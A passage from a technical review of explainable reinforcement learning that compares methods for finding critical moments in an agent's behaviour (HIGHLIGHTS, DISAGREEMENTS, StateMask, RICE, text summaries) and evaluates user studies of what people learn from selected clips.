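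This can produce thousands of disagreements, many of them trivial. Two cars may overtake the same lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore judge a disagreement by where it leads. They compare the last state on the leader's path, s_L, with the last state on the other agent's path, s_D, after the same number of steps:

Importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates, with each agent's action values first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the agents value the end of the leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8, and the end of the other path at 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1. If both paths lead to the same state, the importance is 0.

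The program followed each disagreement for five steps in Frogger and ten in a motorway simulator. Each summary had five pairs of clips. To avoid repetition, the program rejected clips that started or ended in the same state as another clip, or that shared more than a few states with another clip. It also rejected pairs in which the two paths had nearly rejoined by the end.

DISAGREEMENTS needs a simulator that can save and restore the game, so it can't run directly on a physical robot. It also assumes that each agent always takes the action with the highest value. Agents with continuous actions would disagree almost everywhere, because two robots rarely apply exactly the same force. An analyst would have to set a minimum difference that counts as a disagreement. A disagreement summary also leaves out any fault that the two agents share, such as both cars running red lights, because neither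 the choice nor the outcome differs.

### Errors in the scores and how to reduce them

Measuring a moment's importance by the gap in value between the best and worst actions relies on the estimate for the worst action, which a trained agent has usually tried least. Suppose the true values at a moment are 10, 9 and 8, but the network estimates the 8 as 0. The importance then rises from 2 to 10, and the summary highlights a danger that doesn't exist. Using the second-best action instead of the worst reduces this risk, because agents tend to have more experience of actions with high estimated values.

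HIGHLIGHTS can also make the opposite error and leave out dangerous moments. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are deadly may give similar values to every move beside a ghost, so HIGHLIGHTS omits that moment. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may overlook states people consider important, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. For example, a stronger agent could score the moments in a weaker agent's games. A more direct check is to replay a moment with a different action and measure the result. This requires a simulator but not the agent's estimates.

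Action values also assume that the agent makes one unusual move and then returns to its normal policy. A car that makes ten decisions a second can usually correct a steering error a tenth of a second later, so even a dangerous bend may produce only small gaps between action values. Holding the wrong action for several steps would be a better test, but a standard table of action values does not include the outcome of doing this.

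Continuous actions raise a different problem because there is no short list of actions to compare. In Huang and colleagues' study, the car could choose any change in steering angle between −1 and 1, so they divided the range into 200 possible actions and compared their values. Doing the same for Hopper's three joints would produce 200³, or 8 million, combinations. The analyst can instead estimate the mean value from a few hundred random actions. But the gap between the best and second-best actions becomes useless, because the two are probably almost identical forces and the gap shrinks towards zero as the divisions become finer. An entropy score doesn't require a list of actions, but the simulator quirks that Huang and colleagues found can still affect it.

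Scores from different agents may not be comparable either. If one agent's rewards are ten times as large as another's, its gaps will be too, so a single threshold would mark far more of its states as critical. Amitai and Amir's rescaling removes this difference, but one extreme value can distort the rescaled scores, as with IxDRL's value measure. Rescaling also can't make scores comparable when agents have different goals, such as driving fast and keeping a safe distance.

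Ranking each agent's states separately avoids the need for a common scale. Huang and colleagues select the top 10% of states, and HIGHLIGHTS selects a fixed number of clips. But a ranking always produces a full summary, even if no moment was very important, so a summary with ten critical states isn't evidence of ten serious dangers.

Even accurate scores can give a misleading picture of ordinary behaviour. Milani and colleagues point out that importance scores tend to highlight extreme moments, when a poor action could be much worse than the best one. They add that clips of these moments do not show how the behaviours fit together, particularly in complex environments, where the moments may be far apart in time. Sequeira and Gervasio's sequences from a low-value state to a high-value one partly solve this by showing how the agent gets from a difficulty to a goal.

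Random clips give a fairer picture of routine behaviour, and Septon and colleagues used them as a baseline for this reason. But if emergencies make up 1% of an agent's steps, five random moments will include no emergencies about 95% of the time. A summary could combine random clips with important ones and label each important clip with how often similar situations occur. Amir and Amir also recommend telling viewers how likely the selected states are, so that they don't give too much or too little weight to one event.

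*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. It records 50 complete episodes for each agent and uses rules to turn every observation and action into a short description. A large language model then summarises the agent's behaviour from these descriptions. According to the summary for a small gridworld with moving obstacles, the agent usually avoided the obstacles but sometimes took longer routes or made unnecessary turns when they were close together. A viewer might not notice this pattern in five clips because it covers many moments.

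The method does not need action values or even action probabilities, so it works with any learning algorithm. But it depends on the form of the observations, because the program must first describe each one in words. Simple rules were enough for the gridworlds in which Admoni and colleagues tested it. For an agent that plays from pixels, the program would need a reliable image captioner, while text observations might need little conversion. A language model's summary can also include plausible behaviour that never happened, and a reader can't detect this from the summary alone. Linking each statement to the episodes that support it would let the reader check it against the recordings.

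## How can a moment's effect on the outcome be measured?

The gap between an agent's action values only estimates how much a choice matters, and the estimate may be wrong. Two other kinds of method use the results of play. One kind learns from recorded episodes which time steps are associated with a high or low return. The other changes the agent's actions and measures how the return changes.

### Learning from recorded episodes

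*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an agent's final reward from the record of a game. The model combines a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, with an interpretable predictor that shows how much each time step contributes to the predicted reward.

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is designed for security applications, such as agents that alter malware to get past a detector. According to the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues, AIRS uses a deep network to estimate how much each state contributes to the final reward of a single episode, while EDGE explains the policy as a whole.

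*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which learns to predict an episode's return from video, then masks parts of the video to find the states that the prediction depends on. If the predicted return is 0.9 for the whole video and 0.3 without a few frames, those frames change the prediction by 0.6. This method can also explain an agent that receives joint angles, if the simulator can draw the robot.

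Once the recordings exist, these methods can work without a simulator, which helps when experiments would be dangerous or expensive. But according to the survey, the methods' fidelity depends heavily on the recordings, and they have trouble measuring the importance of states the recordings lack. Suppose a Frogger agent always jumps away from an approaching car and survives every recorded game. No recording shows what happens if it stays, so the model has no evidence that this choice decides whether the frog lives.

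A time step can also predict the return without affecting it. In one game of StarCraft II, the opponent had already lost its army, and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders. The final frames made the victory obvious, so a model that predicts returns could rate them as important even though the agent's actions no longer mattered.

### Replacing actions with random ones

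An analyst can measure a moment's effect directly by restoring the simulation to that moment, forcing a random action, letting the agent finish the episode and comparing the return with the original. Chance affects each run, so every moment needs many repeats. Testing every moment of a 1,000-step robot episode 100 times, with an average of 500 steps remaining, takes 50 million simulated steps.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to find the important moments. At each time step, this mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. The agent acts as usual if the output is 0, and a random action replaces its choice if the output is 1. The agent stays fixed, so the mask network can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the agent as part of its environment.

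The mask network tries to replace many actions while minimising

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the average discounted return. A moment's importance score is the probability that the network leaves the agent alone. In Pong, the agent's actions matter little while the ball is flying towards the opponent, so the network can randomise them. It has to leave the agent in control as the ball approaches its own paddle.

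The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, so it works with any learning algorithm. The form of the observation affects only the design of the mask network. Cheng and colleagues used an image network for Pong and other designs for robot measurements and playing cards.

Masking, which replaces an agent's actions with random ones, changed the average return by 5.17% across ten games, from no change in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. However, the bonus that encourages masking was zero in five of the games. In those games, a network that never replaced an action would satisfy the objective perfectly, so it is unclear why training did not reach that solution.

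StateMask can also miss moments whose effects cancel out, a limitation acknowledged in its paper. If randomising one moment lowers the return by 5 and randomising another raises it by 5, randomising both leaves the return unchanged. The network can therefore mask both, and neither counts as critical.

### The link to action values

If an agent always takes the best action, replacing one action with a random one lowers its return, on average, by the gap between the best action value and the mean. Huang and colleagues use this gap to define a critical state. If the action values are accurate, randomising a single step provides no information beyond this gap.

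StateMask excludes the agent's own choice when it picks a random action. Compared with picking from all N actions, this multiplies each gap by N/(N − 1), which does not change the ranking if every state has the same number of actions.

When a mask randomises many steps, the total loss still depends on the same gap. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, use a standard result to show that

η(original) − η(masked) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[m(s) × (V(s) − mean Q(s,a))]

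Here V(s) equals the best action value in s if the agent always takes the best action, m(s) is the probability that the mask randomises the action in s, and E is an average over the states that the masked agent visits. Interactions between masked steps affect which states are included in this average, because random actions can take the agent to states it would normally avoid.

On a dangerous bend, replacing one of the agent's steering commands with a random one makes little difference, because the car can correct a single error. But if one random command lowers the total reward by 0.1 in the middle of the lane and by 5 at the edge, ten in a row may lower it by far more than 10 × 0.1 = 1, because the first few push the car towards the edge. A mask network therefore has to leave the agent in control often enough to keep the car on the road.

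The two approaches therefore differ mainly because the agent's action values may be wrong and the masked steps may interact. The mask network can also make errors by failing to find the best mask.

LazyMDP, which Jacq and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a similar idea during training. The agent can leave a decision to a default policy, and it is penalized whenever it takes control. It should take control only where the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so the states where it does are the important ones. The 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues calls them "non-important", which appears to be a mistake. The StateMask paper ranks critical steps by LazyMDP's "lazy gap", the same difference between the best and mean action values.

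If the default policy is random and all episodes have the same length, subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each controlled step is equivalent to adding 0.01 for each random one. But LazyMDP learns which actions to take as well as when to take control, so it explains a newly trained agent, whereas StateMask explains an existing one.

RICE is mainly a method for improving trained agents, but it includes a simpler version of StateMask. It assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than following the agent's policy. Masking then can't raise the return, so the network can simply maximise the reward plus a small bonus, α, for each random action. This cut training time by an average of 16.8%. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 1,000-step episodes, the network trained on 300,000 samples, compared with 50 million steps for the direct approach.

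For a step considered on its own, the best mask randomises the action if the loss is less than α. A fully trained mask could therefore give most steps a score close to 0 or 1, and a step with a loss slightly above α could score about the same as one with a loss a hundred times larger. The order of the critical steps would then depend partly on how far training had progressed.

The assumption is also doubtful when an agent makes mistakes. If its chosen action is worse than average, randomising that step raises the return, so RICE's network learns to mask the step, which marks the mistake as unimportant. The StateMask paper had already found that a network trained only to maximise the masked agent's return was less faithful than StateMask for agents that were not well trained. RICE's own tests found similar fidelity for its network and StateMask's in eight applications, but its assumption is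 most likely to fail for the weaker agents that need improvement.

### Tests in ten games

Deletion tests for saliency maps remove important pixels. A similar test for moments randomises the agent's actions during a stretch that an explanation marks as critical. Cheng and colleagues used a test from the EDGE paper on 500 episodes per game. They took the highest-scoring 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of time steps and found the longest unbroken run among them. They then replayed the episode up to that run, forced random actions during it and let the agent finish the game.

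The fidelity score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the size of the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. The second term rewards short runs. Suppose randomising 20 steps of a 200-step game produces half of the largest possible change. The score is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61. A run of five steps that produces only a fifth of the largest change scores log(0.2/0.025), or about 2.08. A method can therefore score well by finding a short run with a moderate effect, even if another method finds a longer run that matters more overall.

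StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games, ahead of EDGE, LazyMDP's lazy gap and a baseline called Value-max. The paper reports these scores only in charts, but it gives numbers for a related test in which an attacker interfered with the agent's actions at the 10% of time steps that each method rated most important. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, for seven of the games.

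| Game | Observation | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84×84 image | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, a robot running past a blocker | 380 numbers | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend, a robot penalty shootout | 380 numbers | −10.5 | −24.6 | −28.3 | −28.4 |
| Connect 4 | Encoded board | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| Breakthrough, a board game | 8×8 board | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
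| DouDizhu | Encoded cards | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 919 numbers | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask did best in every row, although its lead in Kick-And-Defend was negligible. With attacks on 30% of the steps instead, all four methods lowered the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points, and Value-max did slightly better than StateMask in Kick-And-Defend. The table doesn't include attacks at randomly chosen moments, so it does not show how much of the damage depended on which moments were chosen.

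Cheng and colleagues suggest that EDGE's model struggles with long episodes, which would fit its poor result in DouDizhu. They attribute the Value-max baseline to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but Value-max ranks moments by state value, while both earlier methods use gaps between action values. The experiment therefore did not test Amir and Amir's method, HIGHLIGHTS, and it tested Huang and colleagues' rule only under the name LazyMDP.

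The lazy gap did worse than StateMask, even though both measure how much random actions worsen the outcome. Interactions between steps may explain part of this, and so may errors in the action values, which the researchers had to estimate for agents that did not provide them.

### Does the test favour StateMask?

StateMask learns the steps at which an agent can act randomly without changing its reward. The fidelity test randomises actions at the other steps and checks whether the reward changes. Because training and testing both randomise actions and measure the effect on reward, StateMask has an advantage over methods trained to predict returns. VisionMask had a similar advantage when researchers measured whether its masks preserved the agent's actions.

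Random actions remove the agent's decision at a moment, much as black patches remove pixels, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The running robot in You-Shall-Not-Pass chooses 17 forces at each step. Random forces make it thrash about, so the test may mainly identify moments when it could easily fall. Someone deciding whether to trust the robot may care more about a moment when it could reasonably have gone left or right, and random forces are a poor way to measure the importance of that choice.

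A fairer comparison would replace the agent's actions in several ways, such as with the second-best action, no action or another competent agent's choice. If StateMask still came first, the result would depend less on how its network was trained. The comparison should also report whether each change helped or harmed the agent, because the fidelity score uses the absolute change in reward and so counts correcting a mistake as much as ruining a good move.

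### Retraining from critical states

Another test is whether practice at the selected moments improves the agent. This test does not require the explanation to predict the effect of random actions, so it is less closely tied to StateMask's training.

The StateMask paper tried this by restarting training at critical moments. The improvements were small, at 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. StateMask did better than the other methods in all four games.

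Cheng and colleagues found in *RICE* that practising only from critical states can cause overfitting. One agent, which altered malware to evade a detector, succeeded in 33.8% of runs before retraining. After practising only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs from those states but only 36.2% of runs from the normal start. Training from a mixture of critical and normal starts raised the success rate from the normal start to 58.4%.

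RICE combines this mixture with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which increased the malware agent's success rate to 68.2%. To find a critical state, it runs the original agent for one episode and selects the state with the highest mask score. It then restores the simulator to that state and continues training with Proximal Policy Optimization.

The most useful comparison repeats this whole procedure with randomly chosen states instead of the critical ones. The table shows how much the final reward changed in each case, except for malware, where the figures are percentages and percentage points.

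| Task | Before retraining | Change with random states | Change with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | +90 | +104 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 3,769 | +201 | +214 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | −5.79 | +2.68 | +3.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | +108 | +115 |
| Selfish mining, a way to earn extra cryptocurrency | 14.36 | +0.73 | +2.20 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −2.30 | +3.62 |
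| Driving | 10.30 | +1.42 | +6.73 |
| Malware evasion | 42.2% | +6.4 | +15.3 |

In the four robot tasks, retraining from random states produced 86% to 94% of the improvement, so most of it came from parts of the procedure other than the selection of states. Selecting the states made a much larger difference in the other four tasks. In network defence, retraining from random states made the agent worse.

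RICE also compared its mask with AIRS in the four robot tasks. States chosen by AIRS led to better results than random states but worse than states chosen by the mask. In Reacher, for example, the final rewards were −3.11 for random states, −2.89 for AIRS and −2.66 for the mask. Some of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so this is only modest evidence that intervention works better than learning from recordings.

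Cheng and colleagues point out that a critical state isn't always a good place to practise, because the agent may already know the best action there. Before a penalty kick, for example, a random action would make the outcome much worse, but a skilled robot may have nothing left to learn. Less critical states can also be worth practising in, because an agent may make many small errors there that are easy to correct, even if none has a large effect individually.

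The mask scores also led the researchers to a fault in the malware task's reward rule, which encouraged useless repetition. The agent often compressed the same file several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but only the first compression had a high importance score. The task calculates the reward at each step by comparing the detector's current score with its original score. If the first compression lowers the detector's score by 0.2 and later ones do nothing, the agent still receives 0.2 each time.

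### Critical turns in text

For an agent built on a language model, a moment may be a whole turn, in which the agent reads a message and replies or uses a tool. Recorded-episode methods could learn to predict success from transcripts, but they would still not measure the effect of replies the agent never tried. Cheng and colleagues describe explaining reinforcement learning in language models as an open challenge, and the methods they cover for these models mostly trace behaviour to training data.

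StateMask's random actions are hard to apply to text, because a random string of words would ruin almost any turn, and nearly every turn would seem critical. A more realistic test would replace the reply with another from the same model. But the average loss from this replacement is zero, because the state value is the average action value under the agent's policy.

The analyst therefore has to measure how much the results vary from one reply to another. Suppose five possible replies at one turn lead to success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, while all five at another turn lead to 0.6. The average is 0.6 at both turns, but the choice of reply matters only in the first case.

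This test can require many runs. For example, trying five replies at each of 20 turns and completing the task four times after each reply takes 400 runs. The analyst also has to restore the environment before every run, which is simple in a text game but may be impossible after the agent has sent an email. Each new reply becomes part of the history that the agent reads later, so the analyst can't change one turn and keep the rest of the transcript as it was.

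A turn can be important even when variation is low. If the model makes the same mistake in all five replies, they may all fail, and the choice will seem not to matter. Replies from a different model or a person could reveal the mistake, but they would measure what a better choice could achieve, not how much the agent's own replies vary.

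## What do people learn from selected moments?

Viewers may learn little about an agent from a moment that has a large effect on the outcome. Researchers test what people learn by showing them selected moments and asking questions with known answers, such as which agent is better, where an agent fails or what it will do next. The results depend on which moments people see, how similar the agents are and what appears beside each clip.

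### Telling strong agents from weak ones

The early studies tested judgements of overall skill and trust. Amir and Amir showed people highlights of three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the highlights helped viewers judge the agents' relative performance more accurately than the baseline summaries did.

Huang and colleagues tested critical states with two Pong policies, one trained much longer than the other. Participants saw critical states from both, then said whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take control from it in a series of other states. Their trust was appropriate to how well the policies played.

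In both studies, the agents differed in how long they had trained, so a viewer could do well by spotting obvious mistakes. The results show that a few clips can reveal a large difference in skill, but not that viewers can identify a particular weakness or choose between two good agents.

### Eleven kinds of Frogger summary

Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know which moments help people see both an agent's strengths and its weaknesses. They used the three Frogger agents described earlier. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The cautious agent, which had a longer range, reached level 2.0, and the agent with the river penalty stayed on level 1.

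They recruited 82 people online and excluded five who had rushed the survey or failed most of a quiz about the game, which left 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, chosen at random:

- Six kinds had four clips of one type of moment: frequent, rare, certain, uncertain, value maxima or value minima.
- Three kinds combined opposites, such as two frequent and two rare moments.
- One kind had six clips, one of each type.
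- The last kind was a single sequence from a value minimum to a value maximum.

Each clip had 21 steps and lasted about five seconds. Videos of all three agents appeared side by side, without the score, level or remaining lives. The researchers called the agents "players" and told participants that the players were different each time, so that people would not carry over what they had learned.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the statements that each player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help to improve. They also marked the regions of the screen where it spent the most time and where it needed practice.

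To score the ratings, Sequeira and Gervasio converted each agent's average rating into a share of the total, so the three shares added up to 1. They did the same with the agents' true results, using the average level for the first statement and the average number of lives lost for the second. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible.

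The table gives these scores, and lower is better. The last column shows the average of the six scores for the questions about regions (two questions for each of three agents).

| Moments shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help | Regions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Rare | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Value maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
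| Value minima | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| One of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Single sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

People who saw only rare moments wrongly thought the cautious agent was the most likely to reach advanced levels. A score as high as 0.92 is possible only if viewers put the wrong agent first. However, they accurately judged which agents needed help. People who saw only frequent moments judged the levels correctly but misjudged which agents needed help. Viewers who saw both frequent and rare moments scored 0.06 on both questions.

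The best evidence for mixing opposites comes from combining frequent moments, which show an agent's routine, with rare ones, which can show where it fails. Combining maxima with minima also worked better than showing minima alone. But combining moments when the agent was certain with moments when it was uncertain led to worse judgements about levels than showing either kind alone.

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead viewers. The scores for certain moments partly contradict this, since they were low on both questions about skill, and viewers of those moments could rank the agents correctly. However, these viewers had a poor idea of where the cautious agent spent its time (0.70) and where it needed practice (0.63).

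### Why one clip of everything did not work

The summary with one moment of every kind had six clips instead of four, but it scored only 0.52 on the question about levels, mainly because people misjudged the cautious agent. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety may have confused viewers, and that the agent may have looked worse than it was because half of the clips showed it in rare, uncertain or unpromising situations.

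The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because half of the clips in the frequent-and-rare summary also showed rare situations. Repetition is a more likely explanation, because two clips of the same kind let a viewer check whether a behaviour recurs. With only one clip of each kind, a viewer who sees the frog hesitate can't tell whether it often does so. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding a short description of what each clip represents, which might solve this problem, but they did not test it.

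The mixed summary also did better on the questions about regions than on overall skill. Its average of 0.27 was the fourth best of the eleven. Variety apparently helped people see where the agents played, even though it made their skill harder to judge.

The single sequence did well on both questions about skill, at 0.12 and 0.02, perhaps because viewers don't have to connect separate clips. It was not necessarily much quicker to watch, though, since a sequence could last up to 80 steps and four ordinary clips total 84.

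### Limits of the Frogger study

The agents chose their actions from tables of values and received only four symbolic features. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that this matters little for the viewers, who saw only the screen and didn't know that the players were programs. But the summaries relied on visit counts, so a deep agent would need another way to find frequent and rare moments, and viewers might learn something different from those moments.

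Watching the agents side by side also let people compare them. The best agent may have looked good because the other two were worse. Someone deciding whether to use a single agent usually has no others to compare it with, so they might learn less from the same clips.

The scoring has problems too. Sequeira and Gervasio chose the thresholds for "high" and "low" divergence after the experiment, to pick out results for discussion. They also converted ratings into shares with an exponential function, which can exaggerate small differences. Average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 become shares of 45% and 55% at a temperature of 1, but 2% and 98% at a temperature of 0.05. A very high divergence may therefore come from a small mistake in the ratings.

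For the agent with the river penalty, the measure of where it needed practice was misleading. It counted deaths in each region but left out lives lost to the time limit. This agent never jumped into the river, so by this measure it needed no practice there. But Sequeira and Gervasio say the agent struggled most with jumping onto the logs. A viewer who noticed this difficulty and marked the river as a place to practice would have increased the error score.

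Another of their measures compared the ratings of each agent with its own record, rather than with the other agents. For the agent with the river penalty, the result was 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 for all eleven summaries, on both questions about skill. This is probably a fault of the measure, which compares the spread of the ratings as well as their average. This agent finished every game on level 1 with all three lives lost, so its record had no spread, and any disagreement among the viewers would have produced a score near 1.

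### Choosing between two capable agents

Amitai and Amir tested whether people could choose the better of two Frogger agents when both played reasonably well. An expert agent averaged about 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. An earlier experiment had confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare Frogger agents that differed greatly in skill.

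The 74 participants compared all three pairs of agents. Some saw separate highlights for each agent, and the others saw clips in which the two agents disagreed, with both paths on the screen. People who saw highlights often failed to pick the better agent. In their comments, they worried that the expert was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on every pair.

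One clip can spoil a summary that has only five. Seeing what the other agent would have done in the same situation helps the viewer judge such a clip. The difference between the two weaker agents is less certain than it appears from the statistics, because Amitai and Amir calculated each agent's average score from only ten games.

In a second experiment, 45 people judged what motorway-driving agents prioritised most, such as speed or distance from other cars. For one of the two pairs of agents, people judged significantly better from disagreement clips than from highlights. Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to chance, because every highlight clip of one agent showed it in the bottom lane. In the other pair, some disagreement clips were misleading. They showed an agent that prioritised a clear lane driving fast in an empty one, which made it look as if it gave little priority to distance.

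*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a divergence measure for selecting contrasting clips, which could extend such comparisons to robots with continuous actions.

### Explaining only the selected moments

Clips show what an agent did but not which input or reward influenced it. An analyst can add an explanation to each clip, and choosing the clips first greatly reduces the computation. Suppose the recordings contain 30 games of 300 steps, or 9,000 frames. A blur map with a sample at every fifth pixel takes 256 passes through the network per frame, not counting the pass on the original frame. Explaining everything would take

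9,000 × 256 = 2,304,000 passes

Five clips of 21 steps contain only 105 frames and take

105 × 256 = 26,880 passes

This is about one eighty-sixth of the work. Choosing the clips adds little, since an agent that learns action values already calculates them at every step. The viewer also saves time, because the five Frogger clips last 25 seconds, while 9,000 steps at the same speed would last about 36 minutes.

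However, the analyst learns nothing about the other 8,895 frames. Any selection would probably include a cue that the agent uses all the time, such as the hint pixels in the cheating experiment, but a summary of emergencies could omit a cue that matters only in routine play.

### Adding saliency maps

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined highlight videos of Pac-Man agents with saliency maps. They used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select the moments shown and layer-wise relevance propagation to create the maps. They tested whether people understood the agents' strategies, could identify the better agent and were satisfied with the explanations.

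The choice of moments helped more than the maps did. Amitai and Amir cite the study as evidence that highlights work better than random clips. Septon and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the study, report that the maps added little to people's understanding and were hard to interpret correctly. The videos may have made the maps harder to interpret, because the marked regions changed while people were trying to read them.

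### Adding reward decomposition

Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which separates an action value by type of reward. The network learns one action value for each type, c, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

For example, suppose a driving agent gives "move right" a value of 9, made up of 6 for reaching the right-hand lane, 2 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. A bar chart of the three parts would show that the agent is moving mainly to reach the right-hand lane.

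The chart has the same form whether the agent receives pixels or a table of numbers. But the designer has to divide the reward into types and train the agent with a separate output for each, so this method can't explain an existing agent that has only one output. The reward types also have to make sense to the viewer.

The experiments used four motorway agents and three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different priorities. After exclusions, 127 participants remained for the motorway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Each person saw either highlights or randomly chosen moments, with or without bar charts. They then judged which reward in each pair the agent valued more, or whether it valued both equally.

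The bars significantly improved people's answers in both environments. Highlights were better than random moments only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. With bars, choosing the moments by importance made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues also studied agents whose priorities were close. One motorway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. One Ms. Pac-Man agent slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating normal pills. The table shows the percentage of people who identified each preference.

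| What people saw | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, no bars | 18 | 12 |
| Highlights, no bars | 26 | 30 |
| Random moments with bars | 44 | 20 |
| Highlights with bars | 55 | 31 |

Septon and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the combination can help when the difference is small, but the evidence is weak. For the motorway agent, the margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap. In the Ms. Pac-Man case, highlights did just as well without bars. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and no group did better than that with the blue ghosts.

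The task also favoured the bars, because people had to say which rewards an agent valued and the bars show almost exactly that. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the choice of moments mattered so little. Bars might help less if people were asked, for example, where an agent tends to fail, because answering that depends on seeing the right situations.

The format also differed, as people with bars saw still images while those without saw short videos. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the bars from that of having time to examine a still picture. The same problem affects comparisons with the saliency study, which used videos. Huber's thesis covers both studies and a third on altered images that would change the agent's action. He concludes that interactive images work better than videos and that explanations built into the agent did better than those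 calculated afterwards. Reward decomposition had both advantages in these studies, as well as a well-matched task, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Preference, confidence and correct answers

People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them understand the agent any better. Admoni and colleagues found this when they compared summaries written by a language model with highlight videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small gridworld. One agent could see everything in front of it, one could see only a 3×3 area, and one acted at random.

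The 192 participants first watched two minutes of complete games by one agent, then rated both kinds of summary. The text had higher ratings on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of them thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

They then took a test with right and wrong answers. Each person received a text or video summary and had to choose which of three 20-second recordings showed the same agent. Text and video did not differ significantly for any of the three agents, and neither format was consistently ahead. According to the abstract, the text summaries "match or surpass" the videos in this test. The results support only "match", and even that is uncertain because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two formats work equally well.

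For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had received only the rewards and descriptions of the observations and actions, so any reasons it gave were interpretations, and the fluent text may have made them seem more certain than they were.

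Six experts checked summaries of six agents. On average, the summaries covered 81% of the points the experts had made, and the experts agreed with 82% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. This suggests most of the content was right. But the experts had watched only about two minutes of play, while the language model had descriptions of 50 games, so the experts might have rejected a true statement about behaviour they hadn't seen, or missed a rare behaviour that the summaries also left out.

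Other studies also found little connection between people's opinions and their understanding. The type of Frogger summary strongly affected how well people judged the agents but had no significant overall effect on their confidence. People who saw only rare moments had little indication that they had ranked the agents wrongly. In Amitai and Amir's experiments, disagreement clips helped people choose the better agent without making them significantly more confident or satisfied.

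In Septon and colleagues' motorway experiment, satisfaction was about the same with and without bars, although the bars led to better answers. For Ms. Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for highlights, bars or both, compared with 4.93 for random clips alone. Satisfaction was therefore nearly the same for bars and highlights, even though the bars led to many more correct answers.

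Satisfaction matters because people may not use a tool they dislike, but a high rating can't replace a test of what they learned. Confidence ratings are more useful when researchers compare them with accuracy for each answer, which shows whether people know when they might be wrong. That awareness is important for someone who has to decide when to take control from an agent.

### When there is no natural picture

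All the clips above show a game, a road or a grid. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls summaries unsuitable for tasks without visual input, such as personal assistants. That claim is too broad, because a simulator can draw Hopper's leg even though the agent receives only numbers, and a camera can film a real robot while the robot records its sensor readings.

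Medical, financial and network data are harder to display. Lage and colleagues tested a medical example, in which an agent chose among four combinations of two HIV drugs based on six blood measurements. Each moment appeared as a bar graph with the agent's choice above it. After studying 12 moments, participants predicted the agent's choice in nine new ones.

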